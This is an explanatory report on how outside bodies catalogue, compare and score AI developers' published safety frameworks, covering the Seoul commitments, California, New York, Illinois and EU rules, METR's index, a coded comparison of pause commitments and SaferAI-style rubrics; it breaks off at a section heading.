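# Independent monitoring of AI developers' published safety frameworks

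## What AI developers publish about safety, and who reads it

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer sets out how it will identify, test for and limit severe risks from its most capable models. At least twelve companies have published one, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The most familiar of developers' other disclosures is the system card, which comes out with a new model and reports the company's tests, their results and the safeguards.

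Several organisations outside AI companies and governments collect, compare and summarise the safety documents that developers publish. They cannot demand a document or fine a company that refuses, so they depend on what developers choose to publish and, since January 2026, on what a few laws require developers to publish. Comparison is slow because each company uses its own terms, and the texts keep changing. *Published company policies*, an index by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework, five of them from 2026.

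### The parts of a framework

AI developers' safety frameworks have different titles, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Nvidia's Frontier AI Risk Assessment, but most follow a similar plan. The company first lists a few dangers. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found that these are usually chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models that act on their own. For each danger, the company sets a capability threshold, a level of ability at which it must add further safeguards, and tests new models to see how near they are to it.

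Some safeguards protect a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone who steals a copy of them has the model. Others, such as filters on questions and answers, limit what users can get out of the model. A framework may also contain a pause commitment, which is a promise to stop developing or releasing a model if the required safeguards are not in place. It should also name who reads the test results, who approves a release and who can block one.

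*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes two measurements as the ideal core of a safety framework. One tracks the danger, such as a model's score on a test of weapons knowledge, and the other tracks the safeguard, such as the share of harmful requests that the filters stop. If the danger reaches its threshold, the safeguard has to reach its own threshold too. If the company cannot achieve this, it should pause.

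Real rules tend to be looser. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* summarises Anthropic's old rule roughly as a commitment to pause development and deployment if the company could not put the required safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. Developers have already acted on a less drastic version of this logic. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each put stronger protections on new models because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon. None of the three had shown that its model was dangerous in this way.

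Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026, with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, so descriptions of the commitment based on the 2025 text are out of date. According to GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, Anthropic argued that some promises make sense only if competitors match them, since a company that stops alone falls behind. Anthropic lowered none of its existing safeguards and added Risk Reports, which assess risk more broadly than a system card does. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the person who led the rewriting, defends the change but concedes that Anthropic was to blame for the impression that it was "binding ourselves to the mast".

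Vague wording also makes the frameworks difficult for readers. Companies often write that they "may consider" a pause or will act "as appropriate", and Stelling and colleagues could not always tell who makes the final decision. Bengio and colleagues add that many frameworks never connect a capability to the harm it could cause, so readers have to guess from a company's safeguards how much risk it accepts.

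### From one company's policy to the Seoul commitments

According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR proposed the idea of safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic became the first company to try it that September. For some months, only a few American and British laboratories had frameworks.

On May 21, 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next AI summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The policy archive AGORA keeps the text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, to explain how it chose them, and to say what it would do if a model crossed one. In the extreme case, it would not develop or deploy the model at all. A note at the end adds that it should be possible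 to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. This requires specific thresholds, because an outsider cannot assess one defined only in vague terms.

The companies also promised to tell the public how they carry all this out, except for details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit. They would share those details with "trusted actors" such as their home governments. The text sets no penalty for breaking these promises and appoints nobody to check whether the companies keep them.

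More organisations had joined by February 2025, bringing the total to twenty. Twelve have published a framework: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. In December 2025 METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six signatories that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. That list is now a year old, and some of the six may have published since. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a report that grades companies, found that the large American developers Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published or updated fuller frameworks by early June.

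Three of the six missing signatories are Chinese, and Chinese developers generally publish little about safety. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and September 2026. It could match published safety results to only 31 of them (3.6%), and only nine of those had results published at or before launch, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. The firm gave no comparable figure for American companies. The Chinese developers may have run tests without publishing them, but outside readers can't assess results they can't see.

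### What the law now requires

Lawmakers have since turned the voluntary practice into a duty for the largest developers. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report by the think tank CSIS, compared six state bills, the European rules, the Seoul commitments and a proposal by Anthropic. It found that all nine share the same core elements: writing a safety framework, publishing it (often with redactions), assessing the risks and reducing them. Bills that went much further failed. The United States Congress has passed no law of this kind, so the rules come from three states and the European Union.

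| | Status in December 2026 | Open to the public | For officials only | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Framework; transparency reports | Incident reports and summaries of risk from internal use, to the Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Signed; takes effect January 1, 2027 | Framework; transparency reports | Reports on catastrophic risk and incidents, to a new office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
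| Illinois, SB 315 | Signed; registration from January 1, 2027, frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 | Framework; transparency reports; redacted audit report | Incident reports and quarterly summaries of risk from internal use, to the state emergency management agency | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU Code of Practice | Final since July 2025; companies choose whether to sign | Summaries, in some cases | Framework and model reports, to the AI Office | None in the Code; the AI Act has its own |

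A transparency report is a public account of a new model that includes its intended uses and, for large developers, a summary of the risk assessment. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the heavier duties in the three states fall on developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have more than $500 million in annual revenue.

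California's law has been in force longest. Under it, a large developer that breaks its own framework faces the same fine as one that publishes none, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). Published commitments are therefore enforceable, which also gives companies a reason to promise less or to word their promises vaguely. Stelling and colleagues note that nobody yet knows what would count as a violation.

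Opinions on this design divide over who checks compliance. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right first step for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Governor Gavin Newsom, who signed the law, said that it "does a little, not enough". In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) value the design for the evidence it produces for later policy. A year after the law passed, they still list how detailed a framework should be among the open choices, and they want California to strengthen the organisations that evaluate and assess models.

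In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on who may audit AI companies, but neither requires developers to hire an auditor. On November 18, the state published recommendations for further legislation, including safety standards and continuing oversight of developers (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*).

New York's RAISE Act reached its final form on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment brought the act close to California's SB 53 and cut the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. New York legislators had also wanted compulsory audits but removed them, as California legislators did with SB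 53 in the summer of 2025. Illinois kept its audit requirement. Its law, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in early July 2026, is the first in the country to make large developers pay for an independent audit every year.

In Europe, the AI Act requires providers to assess and reduce the risks of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the Act is vague about how to do this and that the Code of Practice sets out the method. Providers can sign the Code to demonstrate compliance with the Act. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, lists four risks that every signatory must manage: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

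Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta had declined to sign as of January 2026, according to a copy of the Wikipedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* hosted on Kris Yotam's wiki. Meta still has to meet its duties under the EU AI Act by some other means. The Act, as adopted in 2024, allowed the European Commission to enforce these duties with fines from August 2, 2026.

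### Why a monitor can read some documents and not others

Who can read a framework depends mostly on which rules the company wrote it for. Companies post the frameworks they write for California on their websites. They send those they write for the Code to the AI Office, and signatories publish summaries only where this helps to assess or reduce the risk. Mistral may well have written a framework that only officials have seen. The difference is smaller for companies that fall under both regimes, since they can use one text for both. METR (2025) has drafted an example of such a text, marking which passages come from the Code and which from SB 53.

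The harder gap concerns models that a company uses internally before release, or never releases. A developer's most capable system may be one of these. California and Illinois require large developers to summarise the risks of such use, but the summaries go to state agencies, as do incident reports. In California, the public gets a periodic report of anonymised and aggregated information, according to an analysis of the bill for the state legislature. Readers cannot learn from this report which company had an incident.

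Redaction removes further information. A developer in New York may redact parts of a transparency report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security if it gives a justification and keeps records. Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a section on what the company may remove from its Risk Reports. Some of this secrecy is sensible, because a precise account of how a filter fails would also help people get past it. But a monitor cannot tell from the published text whether a redaction is sensible or merely convenient for the developer.

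### Monitoring, compliance review, audit and testing

People often use these words interchangeably, which makes a monitor's findings sound stronger than they are. Suppose a company has promised to tighten the security around a model's weights before release if the model passes a threshold for cyberattacks.

Monitoring means reading what the company has published. The monitor finds the threshold in the framework, looks in the system card for the test result and a statement about security, and reports whether the two documents are consistent.

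In a compliance review, an outside party examines internal evidence to check whether the company followed its own safety framework, however weak that framework may be. The reviewer can ask for test logs, the minutes of the meeting that approved a release, and the date new security controls went live. Unless the law requires a review, the company decides whether to allow one.

An audit is a more formal check against a fixed standard, with rules about who may do it. Under the Illinois law, for example, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of the published documents, although the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises without taking notes. The lead auditor must sign a report that describes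 and explains any material departure from the law. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

Illinois also requires developers to follow their own frameworks, so an audit there will include a compliance review. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes the audit mainly as a compliance review. California's new laws on auditors set a narrower standard. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, a covered audit under these laws assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law.

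Testers examine the model rather than the company's documents, giving it tasks such as breaking into a protected network and measuring how far it gets. CSIS reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI to test models before release. Such a test can show that a model has passed the threshold for cyberattacks, but not whether the company then tightened its security. If a company's framework is weak, the company may follow it fully and still have a model that fails every sensible test.

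### What a body without authority can and cannot do

A monitoring body can send every company the same questions and publish the answers, along with the names of the companies that did not reply. It can compare each new version of a framework with the last, which is how an outsider would notice a missing pause commitment, and it can compare one company's threshold with another's. Publishing the results puts them in front of people with powers that the monitoring body lacks. If California's attorney general has to act on press reports and tips, a case could plausibly begin with a careful comparison of a framework with a system card.

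An independent monitor cannot force a company to answer questions or reveal redacted text. It also cannot enter offices, question staff, run unreleased models or punish anyone for false statements. In the cyberattack threshold example, the monitor can quote the company's claim that it tightened security and ask for evidence. To find out whether the company did tighten security, the monitor needs an auditor, an employee who will talk, or a company willing to open its records.

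## Collecting the documents and describing what they share

The simplest kind of monitoring is a catalogue, which collects the frameworks in one place and quotes matching passages side by side without grading them. METR does this in two publications. One is an index that links to the frameworks, and *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* summarizes their contents.

### METR's index and its headings

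For each company, the index gives the framework's title and date, with links to older versions. METR says that a listing is not an endorsement and that it hopes to encourage "dialogue, comparison, and critique". The main list roughly covers texts that companies wrote as policies for managing severe risks from AI, so it leaves out IBM's summary of its governance practices and Samsung's framework for on-device AI. But the boundary isn't sharp. Cohere's framework is on the list, although METR notes that it concentrates on risks to Cohere's business customers, such as insecure code and illegal discrimination.

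The first edition of METR's *Common Elements*, from August 2024, compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A revision that November covered eight elements. By March 2025, nine more companies had published a framework. METR split the element on pauses in two, one for stopping development and one for stopping release, and looked for all nine elements in the twelve frameworks. METR published the latest edition on December 9, 2025.

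Under each heading, METR explains why the element matters and quotes the companies, usually with page numbers. In the December edition, METR also quotes the matching passages of the EU Code of Practice and California's SB 53, so readers can see where the law requires less than the companies have promised. For instance, METR quotes nothing from SB 53 under the heading on stopping development, but it does quote the Code, which lets signatories proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable.

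The March 2025 edition contains a full tally:

| Element | Frameworks that include it (of 12) | Companies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Naver, Cohere, Nvidia |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Safeguards on released models | 11 | Cohere |
| Conditions for stopping release | 8 | Magic, Cohere, xAI, Nvidia |
| Conditions for stopping development | 7 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI, Nvidia |
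| Tests that draw out a model's full abilities | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, Nvidia |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 | Meta, Cohere, Nvidia |
| Accountability | 10 | xAI, Nvidia |
| A process for updating the framework | 12 | None |

Five companies have all nine elements: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, G42 and Microsoft. Cohere and Nvidia have three each. The only element all twelve share is a plan to revise the document, which is probably also the easiest to promise.

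Three of those five were almost certain to include every element, because METR had drawn its headings from their frameworks. The tally therefore measures how far later companies resemble the first three. It has no row for what the others added, such as Nvidia's concern with large-scale unlawful discrimination. Readers who look only at the counts will miss these differences, but METR covers some of them in a separate table of the dangers each company lists, and warns in the introduction that the frameworks differ substantially.

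Even the answer to a simple question, such as whether a framework includes a given element, depends on who answers it and when. In March 2025, METR found no conditions for stopping development in Nvidia's framework, but in December it quoted the framework under that heading, for a line about "mechanisms to pause development when necessary". METR also added an entry for Cohere under safeguards and one for Meta under the timing of tests. METR's index shows no new version of any of the three frameworks, so METR most likely read the same words differently the second time. Nvidia's line can be read either way because it mentions pausing but doesn't say what would make a pause necessary.

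The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, has its own list in an issue brief called *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. The brief describes the parts of a framework in general, while METR records which company has which part. Since the Forum's members write frameworks themselves, its list is useful evidence of what developers think a framework should contain. It would be a poor standard for judging those developers, because they helped choose what is on it.

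METR is more independent of the companies, but it has advised developers on writing their frameworks. According to METR's *Featured Research*, companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to models and free usage for its research, although it accepts no payment for its risk assessments. Quoting the frameworks limits how much these ties can matter in a catalogue, because anyone can check the quotations against the originals, though the choice of headings is harder to check.

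### Which document counts as the framework

In 2024 a company usually had one document that could be its safety framework. Some now have two.

Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy. In the current version of that policy, Anthropic says it wants to focus the text on its most important measures and will meet legal requirements in separate documents. It also says it uses "catastrophic risk" in the plain sense, whereas laws such as SB 53 define the term with specific thresholds.

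Critics see a less innocent motive. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, calls the compliance document "significantly thinner" and objects that it defines tiers of risk without tying binding safeguards to them. In this account, Anthropic's legally binding promises are vague compared with its detailed voluntary ones. Gallagher writes from the perspective of the Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns for stricter rules. But whatever Anthropic's motive, if California can enforce only the compliance document, Anthropic can rewrite a promise in the Responsible Scaling Policy without changing its duties under SB 53.

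A monitor therefore needs both documents, because with only the Responsible Scaling Policy it would overstate what is enforceable, and the compliance document lacks the passages on pausing. METR collects both. Longterm Wiki's misleadingly titled *METR's Analysis of Frontier AI Safety Cases (FAISC)* contains a copy of METR's index from March 20, 2026, which lists the compliance document next to the older versions of the policy.

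OpenAI did the same a few months later. On May 28, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit SB 53 and the EU Code, while its Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation". The two documents don't cover the same dangers. Fortune (2025) reported that when OpenAI revised the Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it dropped persuasion from the risks the framework tracks and said it would deal with political manipulation through its terms of service and by monitoring use. The table of contents of the *Frontier Governance Framework* lists risk tiers for harmful manipulation, which the Code covers. Someone who catalogued only the Preparedness Framework would conclude that OpenAI has no threshold for manipulation.

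Titles don't help much in sorting this out. Microsoft's only listed framework, from February 2025, is also called the Frontier Governance Framework.

Translation adds a smaller problem. Naver, a South Korean company, publishes an English version of its framework. One sentence in it describes unusual uses for which a system needs guardrails, "in which case AI systems should not be deployed". METR quotes this sentence as a condition for stopping release. Taken literally, it forbids Naver to release systems that have guardrails, or at least need them. Naver presumably meant that it would hold back a system until the guardrails worked, but a monitor should check the Korean text before recording a promise based on that sentence.

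### Dated copies, change logs and silent edits

A catalogue goes out of date quickly. METR's December 2025 edition quotes version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, including its rule on pausing training, but Anthropic replaced that version eleven weeks later. The quotation is still accurate as a record of December 2025, as long as the entry gives the version and date.

The best protection is to save a dated copy of each document on the day it appears. Some companies make this easier. Anthropic keeps a page with every version of its policy and the date each took effect. For versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, it also supplies a redline, a copy that marks every insertion and deletion. It supplies none for version 3.0, which changed the most. That version's change log calls it "a comprehensive rewrite" and links to a blog post, so readers who want to know exactly what was removed have to compare the old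 and new texts themselves.

The log for version 3.4, from July 2026, is much better. Anthropic lists five changes and gives reasons for most of them. One change reduces internal openness. The company used to share fully unredacted Risk Reports with all staff who had regular clearance, and now promises to share them with at least 200 employees. Anthropic says some information is too sensitive to circulate more widely in a growing company. Readers may doubt that reason, but they can learn about the change from the log.

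Anthropic also keeps an archive of goals it has removed from its Frontier Safety Roadmap, the public plan that accompanies the policy. The archive, *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, includes each goal's original wording, the date Anthropic set it and its deadline. For example, an entry on finding weaknesses in Anthropic's own filters has a deadline of January 1, 2027, a completion date of October 6, 2026 and a removal date of October 19. These details help outsiders tell goals that a company met from goals that it quietly abandoned.

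OpenAI's April 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework shows why a monitor can't rely on a company's own list of changes. In its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised a sharper focus on the most important risks and stronger requirements for reducing them. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, reported that OpenAI's list left out a change to a testing commitment in the December 2023 framework. OpenAI had promised to test copies of a model that it had fine-tuned, or trained further, for a particular kind of misuse.

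The new text on test methods is narrower. As METR quotes it, OpenAI promises to test a version of the model that almost never refuses a request on safety grounds, which "may require a separate model variant". Fine-tuning appears only as an example of what to do "if the weights will be released". The new test serves part of the old promise's purpose, so it is fair to describe that promise as either "dropped" or "replaced by a weaker test". A careful digest would print both passages and let readers choose.

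The rest of the revision divided opinion too. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a comparison of the two versions, found the new one clearer about how tests and safeguards fit together, but concluded that it "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI doesn't say how sure it must be that a safeguard works.

Software can detect edits but can't judge which ones matter. ConductAtlas (2026), an automated tracker, logs changes to web pages with the time and a digital fingerprint of each version. On August 11, 2026, it reported an update to OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework and described the framework as now leading with a piece on cybersecurity. The page it tracked has eight sentences, and the edit changed a link to a featured article. An alert on July 21 also concerned a link to another article, but that time ConductAtlas noted that the edit appeared to be editorial. The framework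 itself is a separate file, so a change to it might not show up on the web page. A monitor would do better to fingerprint the file and have a person read every difference.

### A worked entry on pause commitments

Pause commitments are a good test of the method because companies have changed them and readers care about the result. The entry below uses four codes. A commitment is *firm* if the company says it will stop when its own model reaches a stated level without adequate safeguards, *conditional* if the promise also depends on what other developers do, and *discretionary* if the company leaves itself free to decide at the time. It is *absent* if the company makes no promise to stop. Development and release need separate codes, as METR recognised in March 2025 when it split its heading.

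Anthropic's row of the entry comes from its current policy, and OpenAI's comes from its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The details for Google DeepMind and Meta describe the texts that METR quoted in December 2025, so a current digest would have to check for later versions of both.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document | Responsible Scaling Policy | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Safety Framework | Frontier AI Framework |
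| Version and date | 3.4, July 8, 2026 | 2, April 15, 2025 | 3.0, September 22, 2025 | First version, February 3, 2025 |
| Quotation | "We will delay AI development and deployment as needed" | "halt further development" | "acceptable level of risk for further development or deployment, if, for example" | "cannot be mitigated, we will stop development" |
| Development | Conditional | Firm | Discretionary | Firm |
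| Release | Conditional | Discretionary | Discretionary | Firm |
| Change from the previous version | Same scenarios, but a new definition of the ability that triggers them | Fixed limits on release gave way to a judgment about safeguards | None in METR's tally, which found both kinds of condition in version 2.0 as well | Not applicable |
| Company's stated reason | The old definition had "proven difficult to operationalize" | Sharper focus on specific risks and clearer guidance | To strengthen the framework | Not applicable |

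Anthropic's old pause commitment, in version 2.2 of its framework, was firm. According to the passage METR quotes, if the capabilities of a model in training matched or exceeded those of a model that needed stronger security, Anthropic would pause training until that security was in place.

Anthropic dropped that pledge in version 3.0, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. But in an appendix, the company made two narrower promises about "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace its research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress.

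In the first scenario, Anthropic has such a model, or will soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can argue strongly that those models are safe. It will then delay until it matches or exceeds their efforts to reduce risk. Neither promise applies to what may be the most likely case, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause in that case, and it added this wording after version 3.0.

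A monitor who compared only the appendix would miss the change in version 3.4, because the scenarios read as they did before. But the scenarios apply only to highly capable models, and Anthropic revised the threshold that defines that term. Under the revision, a model has not crossed the threshold if overall AI progress is steady or slowing, even if progress is dramatically faster than it would be without AI tools. Anthropic argues that such a trend might well continue without accelerating. The pause commitment can therefore apply in fewer situations than a reader of the earlier text might have thought.

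OpenAI's 2023 framework had two limits, which METR quotes. OpenAI could release a model only if its risk was "medium" or lower after safeguards, and could develop it further only if the risk was "high" or lower. Under version 2, OpenAI must still stop developing a model at the highest risk level, "critical", until it has specified safeguards that would meet the standard for that level. The rule on release is looser. An internal safety group can find the safeguards inadequate and recommend others, but the chief executive or a deputy makes the final decision and may accept the remaining risk. Fortune reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one.

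Google DeepMind's framework describes when the company may go ahead but not when it must stop. A model that has reached a dangerous level of ability is acceptable if, for example, the company judges that its safeguards have reduced the risk to an appropriate level. The words "for example" mean that other grounds could also be accepted. For security, the company need only consider its protection adequate or decide that the benefits of releasing the weights outweigh the risks.

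Under its framework, Meta will not release a model it rates as "high" risk, and will stop developing one it rates as "critical" if it cannot reduce the risk. Before stopping, it pauses to investigate whether something else would still prevent the catastrophe. If so, it adds the new scenario to the framework and reassesses the model, which it may then rate at a lower level.

### Where careful coders could differ

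Another careful reader could change at least one code for each of the four companies.

Anthropic's promises look discretionary if one gives weight to the paragraph above them, where the company warns that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies and will have to use its best judgment. *Absent* is a reasonable code for Google DeepMind, since the passages METR quotes contain no promise to stop anything. METR still lists those passages under both headings on stopping, presumably because conditions for going ahead imply that the company will stop if it doesn't meet them.

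The word "specified" makes OpenAI's commitment hard to classify. A rule that lets a company resume work once it has written down adequate safeguards is weaker than one that requires the safeguards to be in place. A coder might classify the commitment as firm, because the stop is automatic, or as discretionary, because OpenAI decides when its own specification is good enough.

Meta's definition of critical risk complicates what otherwise looks like the plainest text of the four. A model poses critical risk if it would "uniquely enable" an attack that could end in catastrophe. If a competitor's model already enables the same attack, Meta's model does not uniquely enable it, and the duty to stop may never arise. On this reading, Meta's promise on development depends on other companies almost as much as Anthropic's does, and *conditional* would be the better code.

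Coding is still useful despite these disagreements, but the code should always appear with the quotation, and a digest should print a second coder's view when it differs. METR's tally records only whether an element is present, and it gives all four companies the same entry under both headings. This approach is defensible and avoids most of these disagreements, but it omits the difference between Meta's "we will stop" and Google DeepMind's list of reasons to continue.

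An entry can also become outdated even if the framework's text hasn't changed. In November 2026, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written article in Swedish. A monitor would treat this as a lead and look for Anthropic's own notice to learn which part was activated and whether it involved the pause scenarios.

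On November 30, Anthropic postponed the early training of its next model by six weeks and paused the general release of new advanced models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the training delay proactive and not a response to a security or safety risk. In the essay announcing these steps, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still described stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", while arguing that developers need to slow down. None of this changes the code for version 3.4, because a company can delay a model without having promised to do so. A digest should record the delay in a separate column, with its date and source.

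### What a description leaves open

A catalogue's compilers avoid some arguments they would probably lose, because they don't have to decide whether a firm pause commitment should count for more than good security for model weights, or defend a total score to a company that dislikes its rank. A company may complain that METR quoted the wrong passage, but it can't easily dispute its own words. A catalogue is therefore a reasonable first product for a new monitoring body, and it is useful to people who want to apply their own standards.

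A catalogue presents provisions without rating them, so weak and strong ones can look alike. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) address this in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* by scoring the texts against fixed criteria. xAI's framework, for example, has one of the most precise conditions for release that METR quotes. A model must give dishonest answers less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie. This threshold is public, easy to compare and easy to check against a system card, but it would allow xAI to release a model that lies on 49% of the test.

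## Scoring the text of frameworks against fixed criteria

Several groups have scored AI developers' safety frameworks with a rubric, a fixed list of criteria with rules for scoring each one. They wanted to find out whether one company promises more than another. The results are easy to compare, but they depend on who chose the criteria and what the scorers accepted as meeting them.

### The first scores, in 2023

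Researchers scored companies' safety policies before most of the companies had a framework. On October 27, 2023, shortly before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the British government published *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety*, a list of 42 recommended practices in nine categories. At the government's request, six companies released their safety policies the same day. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues then checked the policies against the list in a rapid review for Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence.

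Fifteen people, including AI safety researchers, forecasters and regulation specialists, scored the policies. They gave each policy two points for every practice it met, one for every practice it might have met and none for the rest, for a maximum of 84 points. At least two people worked on every score. Anthropic scored highest with 82%, followed by Google DeepMind and Microsoft (75% each), OpenAI (74%), Amazon (58%) and Meta (48%).

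Some companies lost points because of how they answered. The reviewers thought Anthropic had misread the questions about training data as being about users' data, and Amazon wrote less than the others. Meta lost most of its points on protecting model weights and preventing misuse, which are difficult criteria for a company that lets anyone download its models. A reader who thinks open release is good for safety would object to those criteria, however carefully the reviewers applied them.

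All six companies met the practice "Conduct research to advance AI safety". Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues suspected that the government had worded it too broadly. They also put their spreadsheet online, so that readers could enter other scores and see how the totals changed.

### A rubric for quality

A year later, only four companies had published a framework. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) proposed grading such documents on seven criteria, with 21 more specific indicators, in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*. Each criterion gets one of six grades, from A ("gold standard") to F ("substandard"). They did not grade any frameworks.

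Two of the criteria, credibility and robustness, concern whether a framework would work if the company followed it. For credibility, a grader asks whether the framework clearly links its tests and safeguards causally to an acceptable level of risk, and whether evidence and expert opinion support that link. For robustness, the grader looks for safety margins, backups for measures that might fail, stress tests and regular revision. The other five criteria cover whether the company is likely to keep to its framework and how far outsiders can check that it does.

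Alaga and colleagues suggest three ways to use the rubric. Outside experts could grade frameworks in a survey. They could also take part in a Delphi study, in which they grade separately, discuss their reasons at a workshop and may then change their grades. Or an auditor with access to staff and confidential documents could grade the frameworks.

These are the right questions, but they are hard to answer consistently. Alaga and colleagues concede that graders may disagree, that few people could make credible judgments and that neighbouring grades may be hard to tell apart. A company also can't learn from a poor credibility grade which promise to add. SaferAI, a French non-profit, instead asks many narrow questions that a reader can mostly answer from the text.

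### SaferAI's 65 criteria

SaferAI published its first ratings in October 2024. Chow (2024) reported in TIME that xAI came last. The scale ran up to five, with scores above four counting as strong, and SaferAI concluded in *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, its account of the system, that every company was far from a strong score. In July 2025, SaferAI released new ratings with 65 criteria and a percentage scale, as Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported. Stelling and colleagues explain the method and results in a paper last revised in April 2026.

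The scorers applied all 65 criteria to each of the twelve published frameworks, giving 780 scores. Each score comes with quotations, an explanation of the reasoning and a suggestion for improvement. The commentary runs to more than 100,000 words, very roughly a thousand for each page of the frameworks.

The criteria come from SaferAI's own earlier proposal for managing AI risks, which borrows from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They fall into four groups, each worth a quarter of the total:

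- **Risk identification:** which dangers the company covers, how it looks for new ones and whether it has worked out how each could lead to harm.
- **Risk analysis and evaluation:** how much risk the company will accept, and what thresholds it sets for dangerous abilities and for safeguards.
- **Risk treatment:** what the safeguards are and how the company checks that they keep working.
- **Risk governance:** who decides, who can object, who audits and what the public learns.

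A score can be 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. Zero means the framework doesn't mention the subject, 50% means it covers the subject moderately well but with important gaps, and 100% means the text could hardly be better. A statement worded as "we may" scores lower than one worded as "we will".

One researcher assigned the initial scores in three of the groups, and a second assigned those for governance. Two more then reviewed all the scores for consistency and sound reasoning.

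SaferAI also decided how much each criterion should count. Multiplying the published weights gives each criterion's share of the total score. Covering the main known risks counts for 5%, and a policy of halting development when safeguards fall short counts for 3.25%. A promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings counts for only 0.19%, so the zero that all twelve companies score on it hardly affects the results. Someone with other priorities could choose different weights and might get a different ranking.

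### From a quotation to a score

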